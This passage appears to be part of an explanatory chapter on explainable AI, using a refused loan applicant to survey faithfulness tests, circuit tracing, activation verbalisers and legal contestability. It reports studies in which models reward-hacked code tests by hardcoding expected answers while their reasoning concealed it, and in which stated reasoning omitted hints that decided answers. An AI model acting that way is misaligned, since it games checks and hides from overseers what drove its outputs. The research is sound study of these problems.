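*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) identifies 362 publications that propose or use automatic measures of an explanation's quality, and sorts the measures into 41 groups. One obstacle to evaluation it lists is that there is no true explanation to compare against, since finding one would require knowing the model's internal reasoning.

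Readers' opinions can't establish whether an explanation is faithful, because a convincing explanation may be unfaithful. If an attribution surprisingly lists the hour of Marta's application as the main factor, a reader can't tell whether the network has learned an odd rule or the attribution method has failed. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate qualities. To test faithfulness, researchers usually have to change something and observe how the model responds.

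### Deletion tests

Deletion tests check whether the factors an explanation cites drove the score. Comprehensiveness is the change in the score when the tester removes those factors, and it should be large if the explanation is faithful. Sufficiency is the change when the tester removes everything else, and it should be small.

Suppose one explanation attributes Marta's score of 0.27 to her debts and another attributes it to her income. The toy network needs a figure in every field, so the bank can't test these explanations by leaving a field blank. Instead it fills in the figures of a typical approved customer, who earns €40,000 and owes €10,000.

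| Factor cited | Score with that factor replaced | Comprehensiveness | Score with the other factor replaced | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Income | 0.27 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.46 |

The explanation that cites debts does well on both tests, and the one that cites income fails both. But these results depend on the figures the bank fills in. If it used the figures for Ben, the borderline applicant in the American example, all four scores would be 0.27 and the tests could not distinguish the two explanations.

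Altered inputs may also be unlike anything in the network's training data. If the bank gives Marta the postcode of an expensive district but leaves her rent at €300, the result is an application nobody there would send. The network may score it strangely because the combination is new, and the test would then attribute the effect to the postcode. The problem is worse with text, because deleting words leaves broken sentences.

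For this reason, Mahale replaces a step's value in an agent's run with one randomly drawn from those the step could have produced, rather than removing the step. Each value is then realistic, but the combination isn't always. When Mahale changed the retrieval in the four-step process and held the later action fixed, the process would have produced the resulting sequence only about one time in ten.

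Developers can also raise a model's scores for sufficiency and comprehensiveness without changing its predictions or explanations on real inputs, as Hsia and colleagues showed, according to Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026). These tests measure how the model responds to altered inputs, which customers never submit, so developers can change those responses alone.

For stated reasoning, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, ask three separate questions. The text is sufficient if someone who reads only the text could predict the answer. It is complete if the prompt would add nothing to that prediction. It is necessary if changing the text would change the answer. With P for the prompt, C for the reasoning and A for the answer, the first two conditions are:

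H(A | C) is low, and I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

H measures how uncertain someone who has read the text remains about the answer, and I measures how much also seeing the prompt would reduce that uncertainty. A text that discusses Marta's debts and recommends refusal is sufficient. If her postcode also influenced the model, the text is incomplete. If the model would have refused her whatever it wrote, the text was unnecessary. Passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee passing the others.

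### Prediction tests

A faithful explanation should help its reader predict what the model will do in other cases. To test this, the bank could alter 100 applications, show one group of people the explanation and ask them which applications the network would approve. Another group would guess without the explanation, because people can get many cases right by common sense. If the first group averaged 85 correct and the second 70, the explanation would have added 15 correct predictions.

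The decision tree's explanation, that Marta had not lived at her address long enough, could fail such a test. Readers would predict that the network would approve her after two more years there, but it would still refuse her. However, the result depends on which applications the bank chooses for the test. If none came from her district, the same explanation would do well.

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose training language models to describe their own behaviour consistently. For example, a model might write that it would refuse one request and grant another. The developer would run both requests and reward the model if its description matched its behaviour. Training can produce a match by correcting the description or by changing the behaviour to fit it, and Pres and colleagues see uses for both. Only correcting the description would make the model's account of its existing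 behaviour more faithful.

An explanation can pass every prediction test and still describe the wrong process. Someone who thinks a model adds numbers by carrying the one will correctly predict that it answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59, even if the model uses a different method.

### Models with a known mechanism

Researchers can check whether an explanation is right by setting up a case where they already know the answer. The bank could invent 10,000 applications in which only the postcode affects repayment, train a network on them and see which explanation methods pick out the postcode. Ribeiro and colleagues did something similar when they tried LIME on readable models. Mahale's four-step process also had a known design, which made it possible to see that the influence scores were misleading. In a real system, the misleading scores could easily have gone unnoticed.

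Researchers often test explanations of language models by planting a secret in the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses models trained to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. A method that reads a model's internal state should be able to find the word. Zaman and Srivastava tested the measures of faithfulness by editing models to create pairs of reasoning texts, one faithful and one unfaithful, and checking whether each measure scored the faithful one higher.

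The bank learns more when a method fails such a test than when it passes. A method that misses a single planted rule is unlikely to work on a network that combines hundreds of factors, but finding the rule doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Do the measures agree?

Researchers have no true explanation to compare with, so they would have more confidence in their measures if different ones gave similar results. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) returned to the 10,276 cases from the hint test in which a model had switched to the hinted answer, and had three classifiers each judge whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint.

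| Classifier | Method | Texts judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Word patterns | Searched for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| Word patterns and a panel | Three language models voted on texts in which the search found nothing | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Judged whether the text treated the hint as a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The classifiers disagreed mainly about what counts as acknowledging a hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the panel method classified 97.3% of the texts as faithful and Claude only 53.9%. Of the texts that only one of them classified as faithful, 883 came from the panel method and two from Claude. A model might write that the professor suggests B, work through the question as if ignoring this, and then choose B. Such a text mentions the hint without saying that it decided the answer. For hints about the grading system, the two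 classifiers' rates were within three percentage points.

The choice of classifier also affected which models looked best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the panel method, with 98.9%, and seventh under Claude, with 68.3%. A seller could honestly advertise either figure. Young does not claim that any classifier is correct, and recommends that researchers report the range of results from several.

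### Training for a better score

Disagreement between measures is a bigger problem when developers train models to score well on one of them. Sun, Wang and colleagues trained three small language models this way in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026). For each question, they generated several reasoning texts and scored them on one measure of faithfulness. In one version of the training, the models learned to prefer the highest-scoring text to the lowest-scoring one. The researchers then checked whether the models' scores on other measures had also improved.

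Four of the measures alter the text by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing it with meaningless symbols, or rewording it. If the text is faithful, the first three changes should make the original answer less likely, and rewording should make no difference.

Training Llama 3.1 8B on the inserted-mistake measure raised its score on that measure from 0.10 to 0.19 on one set of science questions. Its score for cutting the text short stayed at about 0.12, and its score for rewording moved further from the ideal of zero, from −0.02 to −0.04. Across all the models and both sets of questions, training on one of these four measures improved another in 96 of 144 comparisons.

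Another measure leaves the text alone. It weakens the knowledge behind a reasoning step in the model's weights and checks whether the answer changes. Gains from training on this measure carried over more reliably, improving the other measures in 47 of 55 comparisons. But it works by suppressing a meaningful word from the step, and Sun and colleagues warn that it is unreliable for calculations, where the same numbers and symbols appear in many unrelated problems. A bank might not be able to use it for reasoning about loans, which is full of numbers.

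Jia and colleagues kept the usual reward for correct results but changed how the model learned from it. In one method, only the reasoning part of the text directly affects the weight updates. They tested it on a task in which models repaired code and earned a reward for passing visible tests. The models learned to cheat by writing the expected answers into the code, and after ordinary training their reasoning almost never revealed this. Models given the modified training still cheated, but their reasoning revealed it much more often.

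The benefit extended to hints that were absent from training. On mathematics problems with wrong hints, models followed the hints about equally often after either kind of training. With the modified training, about 90% of the reasoning texts that led to a hinted answer reflected the hint at least implicitly, while that share fell during ordinary training. An auditor would find a model with the modified training easier to check, but any shortcut it used would still affect applicants.

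One of Jia and colleagues' measures of necessity, which compares a model's answers with and without access to its own reasoning, ranked two models in the wrong order. It placed a larger model based on R1 above Qwen3-8B, although four other language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged hints in 89.4% of cases and the larger model in 54.3%.

### Inside an addition

These tests would matter less if researchers could read the computation directly. The best-known attempt is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The paper traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated 36 + 59, the addition example mentioned earlier, and found two paths running in parallel.

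One path worked with approximate sizes, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other path worked with the last digits, 6 and 9, which meant the sum had to end in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

The model's explanation, that it had carried the one, matched neither path. Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model produced the answer it gave just before this explanation, and found the same two paths. They suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition through different processes, and that its explanations imitate those in its training data.

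Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how the tracing works. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so they replace the units with artificial ones that are easier to interpret, called features:

1. They train the features to reproduce the output of the layers they replace, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive on any given text. The largest set for Haiku had 30 million features.
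2. They label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One feature, for example, responds when a number ending in 6 is being added to a number ending in 9.
3. For a particular prompt, they calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the answer.
4. They remove the less important features and connections. This typically cuts the number of features and other points in the graph by a factor of ten, and the share of behaviour explained by 20%.

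The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of features connected by arrows. In the addition graph, one arrow leads from the feature for 6 and 9 to a feature for sums ending in 5.

### A surrogate built from the inside

An attribution graph describes a replacement model made of features, which is a surrogate for the original model. Ameisen and colleagues measured how well such replacements imitated a small research model with 18 layers. Their largest replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, excluding cases the original got wrong and easy cases where it was at least 80% confident. The features for Haiku reproduced its layers less accurately, with an error of 21.7% compared with 11.5% for the small model.

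To draw a graph for one prompt, the researchers add a correction for everything the features miss. This guarantees that the outputs match exactly, just as SHAP's contributions add up to the score by design, so the match doesn't show that the mechanisms are the same. To test the mechanisms, the researchers switched off features in the original model and compared the effects with those the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put every effect in the right order. They also made the same changes in both models. The effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

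Experiments on the original model give stronger evidence for particular findings. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed an intermediate step for Texas, so they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California. The model then answered Sacramento instead of Austin. In another test, the model used a feature for adding 6 and 9 to work out the year 1995 in a citation. Replacing that feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the year to 1998. These results are hard to explain unless the features play roughly the role shown in the graphs.

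Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of the mechanism. The graphs also don't explain the model's attention, the process that moves information between words. A graph could therefore show that information about Marta's address reached the final recommendation, but not why attention carried it there. Later work has begun to explain attention too. A full loan file would be harder to analyse than a short prompt, which can already produce millions of connections before the researchers simplify the graph.

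### Would two analysts find the same mechanism?

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale tested whether what analysts find inside a network depends on how they look for it. The study used GPT-2 small, an early language model, and the standard task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". To explain this ability, analysts look for a circuit, a small subset of the network's 32,491 connections that is responsible for it.

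Finding a circuit involves many choices, such as how to switch off a connection and how to measure the effect. Mahale varied seven of these choices, using only options from published software, and 7,561 of the 15,840 combinations tried produced a circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement that a provider could put in its technical documentation under the AI Act, for instance that the behaviour depends mainly on early layers and involves many components.

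Mahale then calculated how often two analyses would lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

N is the number of analyses, and n_c is the number that led to statement c. If six of ten analyses attributed the behaviour to early layers and four to late ones, F would be 53%. In the study it was 73.2%. The most common statement, reached in 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behaviour came mainly from early layers. The next, reached in 28.5%, was that it came mainly from late layers. Two competent analysts could therefore have filed contradictory accounts of the same model.

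| What the analysts agree on beforehand | Pairs of analyses with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| How to measure the effect | 59.4% |
| The size of the circuit, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

Mahale also wrote statements for people affected by a decision, based on which part of the input mattered. Even in the simplest version, which had only two possible statements, the statements differed in 39.5% of pairs. A typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

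The circuits still contained some information. Among circuits of the same size, statements based on real analyses differed 27.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for statements based on random connections. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, so the same figures may not apply to a modern model or a loan decision. If they did, a regulator would have to prescribe much more than a single setting to get consistent filings. Even consistent filings could be unfaithful, since every analyst could follow the same misleading procedure.

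### Putting internal states into words

Instead of building a graph, the newest methods have a language model describe another model's internal state in plain English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of a model. The first, the verbaliser, takes the activations, the numbers that the model produces internally at one word, and turns them into a description. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. The researchers train both copies to make the reconstruction accurate, and they measure accuracy much as R² measures a surrogate's fit. Their systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

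A good reconstruction shows that the description contains information about the internal state, but not that each sentence is true, because the training never checks the sentences themselves. For example, the verbaliser might claim that a text about a historical dynasty mentions a particular king when it does not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such descriptions usually get the theme right even when the details are false, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions for several neighbouring words.

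The descriptions can still help researchers find real faults. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. In another experiment, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of the model's plan for a rhyme, along with the related words, and converted the edited description back into activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

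Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, measured how much four other methods recover from a model's activations. They gave Llama 3.1 8B short texts and took its activations at the last token. They then used each method to answer questions about each text's general meaning and a specific detail, using only those activations. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

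| Method | General meaning | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracle | 0.380 | 0.465 |
| LatentQA | 0.422 | 0.527 |
| Universal Activation Verbalizer | 0.454 | 0.531 |
| AVPO, the new method | 0.625 | 0.623 |

AVPO reconstructs the text, and a separate model then answers questions about the reconstruction, which a person can inspect. AVPO's scores were more than a third below perfect, and even those may be inflated because the model that scored the test also provided the rewards during AVPO's training. In 37% of AVPO's outputs, at least half of the four-word sequences were repetitions.

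A description may also be correct without being drawn from the processing it is supposed to describe. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a common objection, that a verbaliser can guess the nearby text and rewrite it without using the model's internal state. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) raises a related concern, that an explanation may draw on the verbaliser's own processing instead. Secrets planted in a model help to answer the first objection. The same paper cites experiments in which Activation Oracles recovered secrets that appeared nowhere in the model's conversations, so the oracles can't have been merely rewriting the text.

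Developers often adapt a model for a particular customer, and training a new verbaliser for every adapted copy could cost more than the audit. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reduces the work by using one shared system to describe several models, with a small adapter for each.

Suppose that, while the bank's language model is reading Marta's file, a verbaliser reports that the applicant lives in a poor district. If the report is accurate, the model's internal state contained that information. The information may still have had no effect on the recommendation, just as a loan officer may notice an address and ignore it. To find out, a researcher would have to alter that part of the internal state and see whether the recommendation changed.

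## Does an explanation let a person challenge the decision?

Even a faithful explanation may not help Marta if she believes the refusal was a mistake. The bank can truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with €7,500 less debt, but this is advice on recourse, which assumes the refusal was correct. If she would have repaid the loan even with her current debt, she would be paying off €7,500 of debt to work around the bank's error.

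To contest the refusal, she needs evidence that it was wrong. Huang and Grote point out that this usually requires different facts from advice on recourse, which has to concern things she can change, such as her debts. A challenge often rests on things she can't easily change, such as her age or ethnicity, because those are the factors a lender is least entitled to use. One counterfactual is therefore unlikely to serve both purposes.

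### What counts as a wrong decision

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) judges decisions by standards the decision-maker already accepts. A bank, for example, wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't know who will, so it lends to anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above a threshold. The table lists four ways such a bank can be wrong, starting with the strongest ground for a challenge.

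| What is wrong | What it would mean for Marta |
|---|---|
| The decision, given what would have happened | She would have repaid the loan |
| The decision, given her data | People with her income, debts and other recorded facts repay often enough to pass the threshold |
| A decision nearby | The model wrongly approves or refuses some application very similar to hers |
| An estimate nearby | The model misjudges the chance of repayment for some very similar application, perhaps without getting any decision wrong |

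Only the first two give the bank a reason to reverse its refusal. Most models get some similar cases wrong, so finding one such error is weak evidence that the model was wrong about her.

### Explanations and common sense

An explanation describes what a model does, but the reader must still judge whether that is acceptable. Selbst and Barocas (2018) observe in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that people usually make this judgement by intuition, often without noticing.

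Intuition can expose a faulty model. In one example from Freiesleben and colleagues, based on German credit data, a decision tree refused someone a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for slightly more money shouldn't make a loan easier to get, so the tree must be wrong about one of the two requests, though perhaps it should have refused both. The example is also extreme, because the researchers chose the refusal that was easiest to reverse, and the tree was right only 68% of the time, compared with 70% for approving everyone.

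Freiesleben and colleagues invent a lender to show that the problem is general. The lender places applicants on a scale from 0 to 1, where each applicant's position equals their true chance of repaying, and it should approve everyone at 0.5 or above. Its model gives applicants below 0.5 a score of twice their position, and all others a score of 2 minus twice their position. It approves anyone who scores above 0.5.

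| Position (true chance of repaying) | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.74 | 0.52 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | Refuse | Approve |

The applicant at 0.20 learns from a counterfactual that the model would have approved someone at 0.26, and the applicant at 0.80 learns that it would have approved someone at 0.74. People this similar should get the same decision, so each applicant can see that one of the two decisions is wrong, but not which one. In the first case the mistake is the approval at 0.26, and in the second it is the refusal at 0.80.

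LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. Around 0.60, the model's estimate falls as the true chance of repaying rises. LIME would show this accurately, and the applicant could rightly object to it, but the model decides every case within 0.1 of 0.60 correctly. An anchor has the same limits as a counterfactual. The rule "approve everyone between 0.25 and 0.75" shows that the model wrongly approves people just below 0.5, but approving someone at 0.55 is still correct.

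These results assume that the applicant's intuition is correct, and it may not be. A lender can properly refuse a 17-year-old and approve an otherwise identical 18-year-old. Selbst and Barocas accept that intuition can pick out obviously good and obviously bad rules, so an explanation sometimes gives grounds for a challenge. But they warn that intuition fails on the real but strange patterns that people most value machine learning for finding. If the bank told Marta that people who apply late at night default more often, she couldn't judge by intuition whether the pattern was real or a fluke. Selbst and Barocas also want the bank to document how it developed the model.

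### Equally good models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that should, by a bank's own standards, persuade it to reverse a decision. The least familiar is that equally good models give conflicting results. Training a network involves arbitrary choices, such as its random starting weights, and different choices can produce networks that are equally accurate overall but differ in their results for particular people.

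Suppose the bank repeats its training 100 times, changing only choices of this kind, and has no reason to prefer any of the resulting networks. Thirty of them approve Marta and 70 refuse her. If she ought to get the loan, 70 networks are wrong about her. If she ought not to, 30 are wrong. So if the bank picks a network at random:

P(wrong decision about Marta) ≥ min(share approving, share refusing) = min(0.30, 0.70) = 0.30

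The 30% figure applies before the bank picks a network, and it counts wrong approvals as well as wrong refusals, so it isn't the chance that her refusal was wrong. If refusing her is right, the 30 networks that approve her are mistaken, and the one the bank used was correct. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) makes a similar point about medical predictions: disagreement between models shows that a prediction could have been different, whether or not it was correct.

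The disagreement between networks still gives Marta a good argument. The bank can't defend the refusal by citing its network's accuracy, because an equally accurate network would have approved her. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) suggests that a loan case like this may be grounds for questioning a decision's fairness and objectivity. It also proposes a way to make such models agree more by giving up some accuracy. If the bank did this, Marta would have less disagreement to cite, but the bank's prediction about her could still be wrong.

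Many refused applicants may have no such disagreement between models to point to. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that models can disagree far less than the worst case suggests, because models that differ in many ways may still make mostly the same predictions. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes calculating a conflict ratio for each person, which measures how much the models disagree about them, to find the people affected.

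Freiesleben and colleagues want organisations to tell people about any such disagreement in their case. The bank would have to draw the networks at random, without looking at Marta's data, because otherwise it could choose ones that all refuse her. It would also need many networks, because if the true split were even, two networks would agree half the time and the disagreement would go undetected. Training many networks costs money, and each would have to meet the same fairness standards as the one in use.

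### Wrong data and missing facts

A decision based on wrong data is easier to challenge. Suppose the bank recorded Marta's debts as €20,000 when she owes €2,000. Correcting the figure raises the toy network's score from 0.27 to 0.99, and the bank can't dismiss this evidence without doubting its own network.

A counterfactual would reveal the error to Marta only if it happened to mention her debts. If the bank told her that it would have approved her with debts of €12,500, she would realise that it had the wrong figure, but she would not notice the error if it told her instead that she needed an income of €45,000. Huang and Grote therefore recommend showing people the data and asking them to check it.

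Marta may also know something relevant that wasn't in the network's input, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. A student whose essay is flagged by cheating-detection software might likewise produce early drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more facts never makes decisions worse on average, as long as the predictions make the best possible use of them. But the bank has no model of how a new contract affects repayment, so Marta would have to convince a person. The GDPR may help her, since it lets people express their point of view about automated decisions.

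### Decisions based on forbidden factors

Freiesleben and colleagues leave discrimination aside, so their argument doesn't cover what may be Marta's best challenge. If the network would have approved her with a different postcode and everything else the same, she can object to the use of her postcode without proving that she would have repaid.

Huang and Grote think counterfactuals are most useful in cases like this. They also require weaker evidence than Freiesleben and colleagues, because they ask whether it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it isn't enough to overturn the decision. The two papers therefore conflict less than they appear to. The German applicant's odd result would surely justify having someone review the case, even if it might not justify a loan.

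One of Huang and Grote's examples concerns Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. The counterfactual is that he would have got an interview with a better test result. To challenge the decision, he would also have to show that his condition had lowered his result and had little to do with how well he could do the job. He had past job reports to support the last point, but another applicant given the same counterfactual might have none.

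Organisations usually look for the counterfactual with the smallest change, which for Marta could easily be one about her debts. Huang and Grote argue that she should be able to rely on the one about her postcode, even if that change is larger by the bank's measure. Checking for every forbidden influence takes more work, because factors can matter in combination. A hiring model might still reject a Black woman if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were different. Three forbidden factors give seven combinations to check, and ten give 1,023.

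### What happened in 168 legal cases

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collects 168 legal and regulatory challenges to algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025, in areas including employment, housing, credit and criminal justice. Stewart sorted them by how much evidence about the system the challengers obtained. Challengers had full access if they obtained the input data, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases.

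| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing | Success rate in resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Challengers with at least some access won 101 of 109 resolved cases, while those without it won 1 of 11. That one win came in California, which reversed mass lockouts from a benefits system after a public outcry and pressure from legislators. Six challengers failed despite full access, and Stewart attributes all six failures to Section 230, an American law that shields online platforms from many claims over what users post.

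The quality of the organisation's explanation made no visible difference. Among challengers with access, those given a detailed explanation won 34 of 36 cases, and those given none won 33 of 35. The four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no access all lost.

These figures can't show that access causes success, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and people who get the evidence and find nothing wrong may drop their claims. Some organisations settle to avoid damaging disclosures. Experienced lawyers pick strong cases, and judges may be more willing to grant access in them, so a strong case could lead to both access and success.

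The coding is another weakness. Stewart classified every case alone, then reclassified 50 of them two weeks later and reached the same verdict on access in 47. This shows consistency, but not that another researcher would have agreed. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims were general. Specific claims are probably more likely to win anyway, so this rule may have produced part of the result. The paper's tables also give different counts of resolved cases without access, 11 and 13. If challengers won all 17 ongoing cases without access, their success rate in cases without access would rise from 9% to 64%.

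Stewart therefore argues for access on grounds of fairness, since a claim shouldn't be lost just because the person couldn't obtain evidence.

### A right to query the system

Stewart proposes letting people gather such evidence without going to court. After an adverse decision, an applicant would have 30 days to request access to the version of the model that made it. They could submit up to 50 altered applications and see how the score changed, but would not see the model's weights or training data. Applicants would choose what to vary, a choice the organisation makes in an ordinary counterfactual explanation.

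If the score changed enough, the applicant would have grounds to appeal, and the organisation would have to justify the difference. Stewart suggests that an alteration should count if it reverses the outcome or moves the applicant's ranking by more than 15 percentile points. Smaller shifts would also count near the cut-off, as would three or more alterations that fit a known pattern of discrimination.

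In Stewart's invented example, a 58-year-old engineer scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71, and replacing two older technologies on her CV with newer ones raises it to 0.69. The employer would struggle to defend the effect of the graduation year. But the change in technologies may reflect a real difference in skills, which raises the question of whether the two CVs are equivalent. Stewart leaves such questions to whoever hears the appeal.

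Stewart expects the testing system to add a single-digit percentage to the cost of deployment. Stewart bases this estimate on American credit-report disputes, which number about 8 million a year and cost $5 to $10 each to handle. The comparison is loose because organisations would also have to keep old models working. The number of appeals would depend heavily on the thresholds. Stewart estimates that about 40% of alterations would trigger a review with a threshold of 10 percentile points, and about 8% with a threshold of 20.

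Huang and Grote warn that people could also use queries to reconstruct a model or infer private information. Limiting the number of queries reduces this risk but makes it harder to find evidence. For example, fifty queries would be enough to test every combination of five forbidden factors (31 queries), but not six (63 queries). Organisations could cheat by making a model behave better during tests, so Stewart wants regulators to run unannounced checks.

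Many people wouldn't know what to ask. Stewart suggests standard sets of 10 to 15 queries that run automatically. Huang and Grote propose case workers who know the law and the type of model, which would help people like Behm but cost more.

### Would a reviewer notice the mistake?

If Marta wins a review, an employee may have to judge the model's decision after reading its stated reasoning. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well people spot flaws in such reasoning in *Critical or Compliant?*. Each of 800 participants saw one scenario with a picture, a model's judgement of whether the behaviour in it was morally acceptable, and the model's reasoning. The researchers had planted an error in most cases. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, then measured their trust on a 1–7 scale.

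| Reasoning shown | Participants who reported an error | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Important step left out | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |

Participants who missed an error trusted the model almost as much as those who saw sound reasoning. A confident tone made errors harder to spot. 40.5% of participants reported an error when the tone was confident, compared with 47.0% when it was neutral, but trust was the same in both groups. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common flaw in reasoning they had not altered.

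This is a bad sign for Marta, because a text that discusses her debts but not her postcode also has an omission. The participants judged moral scenarios with nothing at stake, so a trained loan officer might do better. But the researchers asked the participants directly about errors, whereas a busy reviewer may not think to look for them.

It is less clear whether fluent reasoning makes people accept wrong answers. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati recruited 125 high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, which few of them could solve themselves. Each participant saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The researchers split the participants into five equal groups and showed each group different material with the answers. The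 acceptance rates for wrong answers given below are calculated from other figures in the paper.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full stated reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

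Palod and colleagues conclude that stated reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures support this only weakly. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by about two. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about five points, but groups of 25 are too small to rule out chance. They also cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw a single response trusted it equally whether or not its explanation was faithful.

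The group that saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, about six percentage points fewer than the group that saw only the answer. A bank could try this in its reviews by having a model also write the best case for approving Marta. That case might still leave out her postcode, so the reviewer would also need the results of any queries Marta had run.

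## What can accountability rest on without a faithful explanation?

Marta's bank, its regulator and the courts can deal with a possible mistake without a faithful explanation of the network. The bank could replace the network with a model that people can read. The regulator could judge the bank by its results. A loan officer could make the decision and defend it. For some kinds of harm, the law can also make claims easier to win when nobody can explain what the software did.

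### Using only models that people can read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for readable models. An explanation that matched a network perfectly would be an equivalent model, so nobody would need the network. Any simpler explanation is wrong for some cases, and a reader who can't tell which ones has little reason to trust it for any. A readable model needs no separate explanation because its rules or coefficients are the calculation.

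Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 facts about a defendant. An algorithm called CORELS learned a much shorter model from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for three groups:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

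The two models had similar error rates on the Florida data. The short one also needs fewer facts, so typing errors are less likely. If clerks enter each of 130 facts wrongly 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one error.

To find its rules, CORELS minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Such searches can be very slow, but this one took under a minute.

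Rudin also expects accurate, readable models to exist in many fields, because when many models fit the same data equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. The networks that disagreed about Marta were equally good models of the same data, so their disagreement also suggests that the bank may not need a network.

Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

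### How much accuracy would a lender lose?

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition that asked entrants to build a black-box model to predict defaults and then explain the model. Rudin, whose team won a prize with a readable model instead, reports that the two approaches were equally accurate.

Newer comparisons are less one-sided. They usually measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to a randomly chosen one who repaid. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

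*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found practically no difference on health surveys. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found a small difference and describes a black box with explanations as a good combination. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference on six loan datasets.

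| Comparison | Readable model | Best black box |
|---|---|---|
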